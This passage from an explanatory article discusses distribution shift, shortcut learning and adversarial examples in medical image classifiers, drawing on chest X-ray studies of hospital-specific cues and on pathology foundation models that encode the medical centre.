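# Adversarial examples and distribution shift in trained classifiers, with medical imaging as the running case

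## What are distribution shift, shortcuts and adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, or a score for each possible label. Developers collect images whose labels they know, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit those labels, so nobody writes the rule for choosing a label by hand. Research groups have built classifiers to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of the skin and tumours in brain scans. Some do about as well as specialists on the images their developers test them with.

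Classifiers of this kind have two well-known weaknesses. Their accuracy can drop when images come from a different scanner, hospital or group of patients than the training images did, a change called distribution shift. An attacker can also often make a classifier fail by altering an image so slightly that a human reader sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In both cases, the classifier seems to have learned to use something other than what a radiologist looks for, and some researchers have proposed that classifiers are vulnerable to attack because they handle distribution shift poorly. That proposal is hard to assess without clear definitions of its terms.

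### Training and testing

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and y for its label, say 1 for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which collapses the lung) and 0 for none. The classifier is a function f(x) with a very large number of adjustable weights. A loss function L gives a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label, and training searches for the weights that minimise the average penalty over the n training images:

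(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The formula doesn't specify which features of a lung image the classifier should use, so the classifier can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss. As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, an animal's tail or ears count no more in this calculation than any other equally predictive pattern.

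Developers usually test a classifier on images they set aside at random before training. The training and test images then follow the same distribution P(X,Y), the joint probability of images and labels, so the average error on the test images estimates the error on further images from that distribution. This test catches a classifier that has only memorised its training images, but not one that depends on a peculiarity of the source, because the test images share it. For example, if most of the diseased patients in a collection were X-rayed on one machine, a classifier that detects the machine will pass the test.

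*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds two practical difficulties. Teams reuse the same test set through many rounds of development, so information from it leaks into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic. Once a classifier is in clinical use, its images arrive without confirmed labels, which makes a loss of accuracy hard to notice.

A model can be tested internally, on new images from the training hospitals, or externally, on images from other hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven network designs on each of four large public chest X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish, and tested every model on its own collection and on the other three. The models performed substantially worse on the collections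 they had not been trained on.

Such comparisons usually use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, chose it because it does not depend on how common the disease is, provided that the distributions of scores within the diseased and healthy groups stay the same. A rarer disease alone therefore cannot explain a fall in AUC from the internal to the external test. As Rafferty and Rajan stress, however, the AUC does not measure how many patients a clinic would miss or falsely alarm at the threshold it uses.

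### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, written P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_use(X,Y). Castro and colleagues classify these differences using a third variable, Z, the patient's real anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly; the image is an imperfect measurement of it.

Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), meaning that the same chest produces a different image. PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante, contains X-rays from machines by two manufacturers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company. The Imaging Dynamics images also have a letter "R" in the corner (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). If a model were trained on one manufacturer's images and used on the other's, the image noise and the marker would differ even if the patients'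 lungs were the same.

In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes. In the data that Pedersen and colleagues prepared, 3.1% of the training images from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.4% in PadChest. In the official test set of ChestX-ray14, the figure is 10.4%, so prevalence can also shift within a single dataset.

Population shift is a change in P(Z), the distribution of patients' anatomy and general condition. Rafferty and Rajan's example is MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset in which intensive-care patients are over-represented, so its mix of findings differs from that of a general hospital.

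The last of the four, annotation shift, is a change in labelling that alters P(Y|X), so the same image would get a different label. CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, has a separate "uncertain" label, while ChestX-ray14 often labels uncertain findings as simply present or absent. In work by Fytas and colleagues, two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-ray studies from the images alone and, separately, from the written reports alone. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' scores and also which model scored best. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) attribute poor transfer between chest X-ray datasets to a shift in the labels rather than the images. If they are right, some apparent failures to recognise disease in new images come from disagreement about what a word such as "pneumonia" covers.

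Castro and colleagues also list manifestation shift, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body. In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together, and we may not be able to tell from a model's outputs which are present. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a new scanner can change the distribution of a model's scores in much the same way as a change in the frequency of the disease.

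### Shortcuts

Distribution shift does not harm a classifier whose decision rule still holds in the new data, but it can harm one that relies on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks, where test and training images come from the same distribution, but fails under more challenging conditions.

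Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on similar test pictures, so such a test can't show which one a network has learned, but counting white pixels stops working if the sizes are randomised.

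Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Some of all possible rules work on the training data, and some of those also work on test data from the same source. This smallest set contains both the shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution keeps working when the data change. People decide which solution is intended, so it is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it. For a diagnostic classifier, the natural choice is a rule that depends on signs of the disease.

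*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on one. In the stars and moons example, the network that sorted by position was fully connected. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. It would have learned a different rule from the same pictures.

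Spurious correlates can come from the world itself or from the way a dataset was put together. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so drains and pneumothorax go together in any hospital. In a particular dataset, a corner marker may happen to be common among the diseased cases. A classifier can use either kind of correlate as a shortcut. The best-known example is a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospital systems, partly by a metal token on the X-ray, which is discussed with the evidence from other hospitals.

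Models can differ in how much they rely on the chest drain, so its correlation with pneumothorax in the data does not establish how much a given model depends on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on ChestX-ray14 reached an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own experiment on the same collection, Pedersen and colleagues used the frozen image encoder of a model called MedCLIP and got AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. The comparison is loose because the drain labels for the healthy images came from another classifier, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye had a drain despite being labelled as having none.

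Distribution shift exposes a classifier's dependence on a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe the extreme case, in which a correlation is positive in the training data and negative in the test data. In one of their data sets, the label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the correlate is the patient's sex. A rule based on such a correlate would do worse than guessing once the correlation reversed.

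### Adversarial examples

The second weakness starts from a single image instead of a new hospital. Suppose a classifier labels x correctly as y. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the pixels that meets three conditions:

- the classifier's label for x + δ is no longer y;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change stays within a small limit ε (epsilon);
- the correct label of x + δ is still y.

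Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) include only the first two conditions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A computer can check both, but it cannot check the third, that the correct diagnosis stays the same. The size limit stands in for that condition, on the assumption that no one would change the diagnosis if ε is small enough. This assumption needs some care with X-rays, because the edge of a small pneumothorax is a faint line. A large ε could allow a change that erases the line, and the classifier's new prediction might then be right.

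The double bars denote a norm, a measure of length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 "norm" is the number of pixels changed. A common limit for small colour photographs is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which means that no value may change by more than eight of the 256 brightness levels, but every pixel may change at once. On a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, changing all 50,176 pixels by that amount has the same L2 length as turning about 49 pixels from black to white.

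Some people use "adversarial example" more loosely, for any image that someone deliberately changed to cause an error without changing its correct label, however large the change. A healthy X-ray with a chest drain drawn on it would qualify. The drawing would exceed the limit of eight levels per pixel, so results about small perturbations do not automatically apply to it.

What an attacker can do depends on access, and a threat model sets this out: what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. A white-box attacker has the classifier itself, weights included. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. During training, a computer works out how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. PGD holds the weights still and works out how the loss responds to each pixel:

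1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed beyond ε from its original value, or outside the range from black to white, move it back to the boundary.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.

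A black-box attacker cannot compute the target model's gradients, but can train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the target. This often works, since perturbations computed for one model tend to fool others trained independently. Ilyas and colleagues think this happens because different models learn similar patterns from similar data.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. Robust accuracy can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. One standard network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues labelled 94.78% of ordinary test photographs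 correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Researchers mainly try to close this gap with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on the worst perturbations found for each image.

### One claim, two readings

The claim that adversarial examples are a consequence of distribution shift can mean two quite different things, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest both in the same article.

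An adversarial example can be read as a case of distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues describe attacks as tests on "model-specific worst-case" data from outside the training distribution. This fits Castro and colleagues' scheme fairly well, because the chest and the correct label stay the same while the image changes, as it would with a new scanner. Unlike a scanner manufacturer, however, an attacker computes the perturbation from the classifier under attack, so each model gets its own shifted distribution. Reading attacks as shift matters in practice if knowledge about one kind of shift carries over to the other, for instance if a model's error rate on noisy images indicates how close its nearest adversarial example is.

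The causal reading is that models are open to attack because they rely on spurious correlates. Either reading could be true without the other. Geirhos and colleagues say that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. One way to test the causal reading is to remove the spurious correlates from the training data, which should make small perturbations much less effective. Another is to compare many models, since those that rely most on shortcuts should be the easiest to attack.

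Geirhos and colleagues base the causal suggestion on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, whose central term is the non-robust feature. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it points towards the right label more than away from it. It is non-robust if an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image can make the average of y·f(x + δ) negative. The term overlaps with "spurious correlate" but has a different meaning. A chest drain is a spurious sign of pneumothorax, but a change of eight brightness levels will not remove it from the picture, though it may disrupt how a particular network detects it. A fine texture in the lung could be a genuine sign of disease and still be weak enough for a small perturbation to reverse. A scanner's noise pattern might be both spurious and non-robust. Evidence that classifiers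 use non-robust features therefore supports the causal suggestion only to the extent that those features are also spurious.

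## What happens when a chest X-ray classifier is used at another hospital?

By 2018, several research groups had reported promising results from neural networks that read chest X-rays, but they had tested those networks on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the first paper to test a radiology network on images from other hospitals.

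They gathered 158,323 frontal X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. They trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, separately on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images, and both together. They used the Indiana images only for testing, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and the test set. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows:

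| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on X-rays from the other hospital than on X-rays from their own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

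People usually quote the result for the joint model, whose AUC fell from 0.931 on new images from its two training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana. This fall looks rather odd because the joint model had the best Indiana result of the three models, and within each training hospital it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's images. The unusual number is 0.931, which is far higher than the joint model's AUC at either hospital separately.

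The joint model also clears more healthy X-rays correctly on the pooled images than at any single site once a threshold is set. Suppose a clinic chooses the threshold separately for each set of images so that the model catches 95% of pneumonia cases. The model then correctly clears 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled images, compared with 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% in Indiana.

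### Sorting patients by hospital

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted a case as positive when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Whatever the reason for the difference, a classifier could score quite well on the pooled images by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image.

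We can work out how well from the counts. Pneumonia was present in 14,515 of the Mount Sinai images and 1,353 of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied a share p = 14,515/15,868 = 0.915 of the images with pneumonia, but only q = 27,881/138,648 = 0.201 of the images without it. Now draw one image with pneumonia and one without:

- With probability p(1 − q) = 0.731, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the program ranks them correctly.
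- With probability (1 − p)q = 0.017, the pneumonia image comes from NIH and the other from Mount Sinai, so the program ranks them wrongly.
- With probability 0.252, both come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half a correct ranking.

AUC = 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857, or more briefly (1 + p − q)/2

Zech and colleagues ranked their test images, which came from a fifth of the patients, using only the pneumonia rate at each image's hospital, and got an AUC of 0.861. AUC usually doesn't depend on how common a disease is, but it does when researchers pool hospitals with different rates of disease, because the hospital then predicts the label.

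This is an upper estimate of how much identifying the hospital alone could help, and doesn't show that the joint model used this information. A classifier that looked only for signs of pneumonia would also rank many of the mixed pairs correctly. The table allows a rough check. For the pooled AUC to reach 0.931 when the AUCs within the two hospitals were only 0.805 and 0.733, the joint model must have correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs with a Mount Sinai pneumonia and a clear NIH image. The same calculation gives about 80% for the model trained on NIH alone, which could not have learned that pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai.

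### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

The two hospitals also differ in their patients, machines and labels, any of which could have affected the results. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The hospital-only AUC in the table below comes from the formula above, assuming equal numbers of images from the two hospitals.

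| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Model, internal AUC | Model, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The two hospitals' machines, image processing and labelling rules differ just as much in the balanced dataset as in the others. The datasets differ in whether knowing the hospital helps to predict pneumonia. When it did, the internal AUC rose, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The internal and external AUCs were practically equal when knowing the hospital did not help, even though the network had not been trained on any images from the Indiana hospital system. In this experiment, then, a new source of images did little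 visible harm unless the source of the training images helped to predict pneumonia.

In each unbalanced dataset, the model scored higher on internal tests than it could have by sorting the X-rays by hospital alone. It seems to have combined the hospital with other information, presumably including real signs of pneumonia, so a classifier that uses a shortcut may still detect signs of disease.

The Indiana results are weaker evidence. The AUC there fell from 0.732 to 0.641 as the link became stronger, but with so few cases the confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). Zech and colleagues tested each model's internal result against its own Indiana result, but did not compare the Indiana results with one another. In the most unbalanced datasets, 99% of the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, so the network was trained on a narrower range of cases. That might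 have lowered its AUC in Indiana even without a shortcut.

### How a hospital leaves its mark on an X-ray

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One of the strongest spots on heat maps of the evidence it used was the laterality token, a small metal letter the technician places in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network could identify the hospital without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

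Such traces come from every stage of making an X-ray. For the usual posterior-anterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff often wheel a portable machine to the bed and take an anterior-posterior (AP) view, with the detector behind the patient. In an AP view the heart is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The detector and the manufacturer's software affect the noise, contrast and sharpness. An archive may compress the file, and whoever prepares a public dataset usually shrinks the images and adjusts their contrast again. Rafferty and Rajan say most datasets do not document how this was done.

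Some of these traces correlate with the patient's condition even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues inspected the images manually and found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white inverted and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. A classifier trained only on one hospital's images, for use at that hospital, can therefore still learn a shortcut, such as predicting pneumonia from the type of X-ray machine.

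Later studies also found that classifiers can identify the source of an X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which of four public collections an X-ray belonged to, and it was almost always right. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a linear classifier was given the internal features of large pretrained models. It picked the right scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of the X-rays, and the right institution out of 37 for 46.6%.

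### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. X-rays of patients with the new disease were scarce, and several groups took all their positive images from one source and their negatives from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then separates the two classes perfectly. In the formula above, p is 1 and q is 0, so sorting by source alone gives an AUC of 1.

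DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call it worst-case confounding when a dataset's positive and negative images come from different sources. They rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 NIH images, which predate the disease, and 408 images from an online repository, mostly copied from figures in scientific publications. They also built a dataset with negative images from PadChest and positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which they expected to be less confounded because both collections came from the Valencia region of Spain. But PadChest came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, and the collections covered different years.

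DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report that the AUC fell from 0.995 on internal images to 0.70 on external ones for networks trained on one dataset, and from 0.992 to 0.76 for those trained on the other. They describe this as losing half of the predictive performance, which is about right when measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Using hospitals from one region did not solve the problem.

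DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the gap. The task might have changed, since an image chosen for a publication probably shows clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Simpler networks had the same gap, so the main network's large size was not the cause.

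#### Evidence from inside the classifier

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted left/right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

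They then trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce images resembling a given set, to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and positive ones as negative. ("Adversarial" here refers to two networks trained against each other, not to an attack.) The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also had different tokens and different brightness along the borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers on these images, but this doesn't show how much of the change came from the lungs and how much from the tokens and borders.

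DeGrave and colleagues tested the suspected cues most directly by editing them by hand. When they swapped the laterality tokens of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.0 to 4.4, still a confident positive. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and at most four swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

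These edits come close to adversarial examples in the looser sense of the term, although in the pair described neither answer clearly flipped.

#### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 overstates how well the network recognizes real signs of disease, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. A shortcut works there if the network can detect the cue in the new images and the cue is correlated with the disease in the same direction as before. It then raises the external AUC just as it raised the internal one.

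Networks recognised the patient's sex and the projection, AP or PA, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on both internal and external images. It is less certain that such features are linked to COVID-19 in the same way across datasets. In the Spanish data, AP views made up 58% of the COVID-19 collection and 5% of PadChest. In the other dataset, they made up 26% of the repository with the COVID-19 images and 40% of the NIH images. A rule that an AP view suggests COVID-19 would therefore have failed between these two datasets, although it might work between two ordinary hospitals that both use portable machines for their sickest patients. The patient's position differed between the COVID-19 and comparison images in the same way in both datasets, and the networks were sensitive to it.

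DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They did not measure how much of the external AUC came from shared cues, so their conclusion is only a reasonable inference. Zech and colleagues had given a similar warning about chest drains. A classifier that relies on drains may pass an external test but miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain yet.

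These COVID-19 detectors probably didn't harm many patients. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the three researchers worked, DeGrave judged that doctors rarely or never used the detectors in clinical practice, since they mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone used it for patients or only for research.

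### Contrast and sharpness

A development team can crop out a token or mask everything outside the lungs, but some shortcuts remain because the lungs themselves look slightly different on different equipment. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied two of these differences, contrast and sharpness, in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They call these shortcuts intrinsic because signs of disease also consist of local differences in brightness, so a team can't simply remove the shortcuts without also removing signs of disease.

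They built networks, which they call shortcut detectives, that respond to these properties and to nothing else of interest:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays without findings from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR and divided them at random into two equal groups.
2. They altered the contrast of one group, or in a separate version its sharpness.
3. They trained a network to tell the groups apart. With no disease in the images and a random division, the alteration was the only systematic difference to learn.
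4. They tested the network on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. It should be unable to separate these, and its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on the network design and the property.
5. They added the alteration artificially to the positive or the negative images. The network should now separate them completely, and it did.

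The fourth step matters because COVID-19 clouds the lungs and might itself change an image's contrast. If that change had been large enough to mislead the classifiers, they would have distinguished Henry Ford patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the detectives on other collections. On COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three collections compiled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as for Henry Ford. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Spanish project that had supplied DeGrave and colleagues with positive images, but its negative images came from the same hospitals and months as its positive ones. The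 problem in DeGrave and colleagues' experiment therefore came at least partly from pairing the BIMCV images with PadChest.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data. The COVIDx model had an internal AUC of 1.00, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medical collections. The Henry Ford model had a lower internal AUC of 0.78 but scored 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere, so choosing between them by internal AUC would have meant picking the model that did worse on outside data.

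This comparison does not establish that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx model's failure. COVIDx may well differ from the Henry Ford data in many other ways, and a detective can show only that a cue is available, not that a particular classifier relies on it. These cues could be non-robust as well as spurious, because they are spread thinly over the whole image and a small perturbation might imitate or reverse them. Zhang and colleagues did not attack their models, so they did not test this possibility.

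### What later studies found

Later chest X-ray studies confirm that performance often changes at a new hospital, but the size of the change varies between studies. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, seven network designs trained on MIMIC-CXR had internal AUCs between 0.760 and 0.893. On CheXpert, from Stanford, their AUCs were only 0.498 to 0.582, which is hardly better than guessing. Differences in labelling software or projection cannot explain the drop, because both datasets were labelled with the same program and Rafferty and Rajan kept only PA views.

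The size of the drop varied. Networks trained on NIH images had an AUC between 0.723 and 0.895 on PadChest. Two closely related networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, had similar internal results on CheXpert (0.828 and 0.816), yet one got 0.590 on PadChest and the other 0.880. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so some of that difference may be chance. If it isn't, an internal test does very little to predict which of two networks will transfer.

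A more recent study found much smaller changes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH data and tested it on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, all with labels agreed by several radiologists. Averaged over the findings that each pair of datasets shared, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. A second network, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern.

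Label errors may explain the rise. The NIH labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and its errors cause some correct answers to be marked wrong. Zech and colleagues had already remarked that a model could do better externally if the external labels were cleaner. The Stanford results are harder to reconcile, because all seven of Rafferty and Rajan's networks trained on NIH images scored between 0.484 and 0.538 on CheXpert. The two teams used different findings, image selections and test labels, but it is hard to see how these differences would explain the gap between 0.82 and chance. The typical size of the drop is still uncertain.

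The two studies agree more closely about thresholds. If all the scores are lower at a new hospital, the ranking of cases, and therefore the AUC, can stay the same, but the old threshold for reporting a finding will miss more cases. With thresholds fixed on NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet caught 42% of the cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and less than 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82. A classifier can also report too many findings at a new hospital. One of Rafferty and Rajan's networks correctly cleared 79% of negative cases at Stanford, where it was trained, but only 32% in Boston.

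Shortcuts may not cause all of these failures. Scores can shift because a new machine produces darker images, even if the classifier relies only on the lungs. A network can also encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to detect disease. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove information about the hospital from a network's internal features before training it to detect pneumonia. The features became less informative about the hospital, but accuracy at other hospitals improved only under some shifts. When a network can identify the hospital almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues found, a shortcut is therefore available, but the classifier may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the cue, or its link to the disease, and see whether the classifier's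 predictions change.

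## Do other kinds of medical images and newer models show the same failure?

A small patch cut from a microscope slide carries traces of the laboratory that made the slide, even though it has no lettered marker and doesn't show the patient's posture. Chest X-rays could still be an unusually bad case because they have such markers and some are taken with portable machines.

To make a slide, a laboratory stains a thin section of tissue, usually with hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A scanner then produces a digital image. Laboratories use different stains, staining procedures and scanners, so the same tumour can vary in colour and sharpness between images. This is acquisition shift, and researchers were testing for it well before the current generation of models. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, includes a task built from the Camelyon17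 lymph node slides, in which a classifier must find tumour in images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

Many developers of pathology software now start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a great many unlabelled slides. The network turns an image of a patch of tissue into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller classifier learns to diagnose from the embedding. This training rewards the network for representing whatever recurs in its images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this can include traces of staining and scanning. The network may therefore still represent differences between laboratories, even if it was trained on slides from many of them.

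### How strongly pathology models record the hospital

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 patches of tissue from five medical centres and patients with five types of cancer. Each centre supplied patches for at least three of the types. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Summed over all patches, the two counts give

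robustness index = neighbours of the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

The numbers of patches per cancer type and per centre happen to follow the same pattern, so embeddings with no information about either would score about 1. Only Virchow2 scored higher, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon (0.84). A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the correct centre for 99.3% of the patches and the correct cancer type for 83%.

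De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the centre contributed to mistakes. They classified patches by their nearest neighbours and, for two cancer types with patches from all five centres, examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the centre played no part, about one in five of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is strong evidence about the embeddings but weaker evidence about the tools that people build on them, because a trained classifier could learn to put little weight on the parts of the embedding that record the centre, while a nearest-neighbour classifier weights all parts equally.

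Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. On their revised index, which runs from 0 to 1, 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer. In one of their examples, a classifier called a clearly malignant sample healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*. The same shortcut was available to Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, in a different kind of image.

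A single index for a model can hide individual patches on which the centre dominates, so Grisi and colleagues gave each patch its own score. Let a be the average distance from a patch to the five most similar patches that come from the same centre but have the other label. Let b be the average distance to the five most similar patches that have the same label but come from another centre. Then

margin = (a − b) / (a + b)

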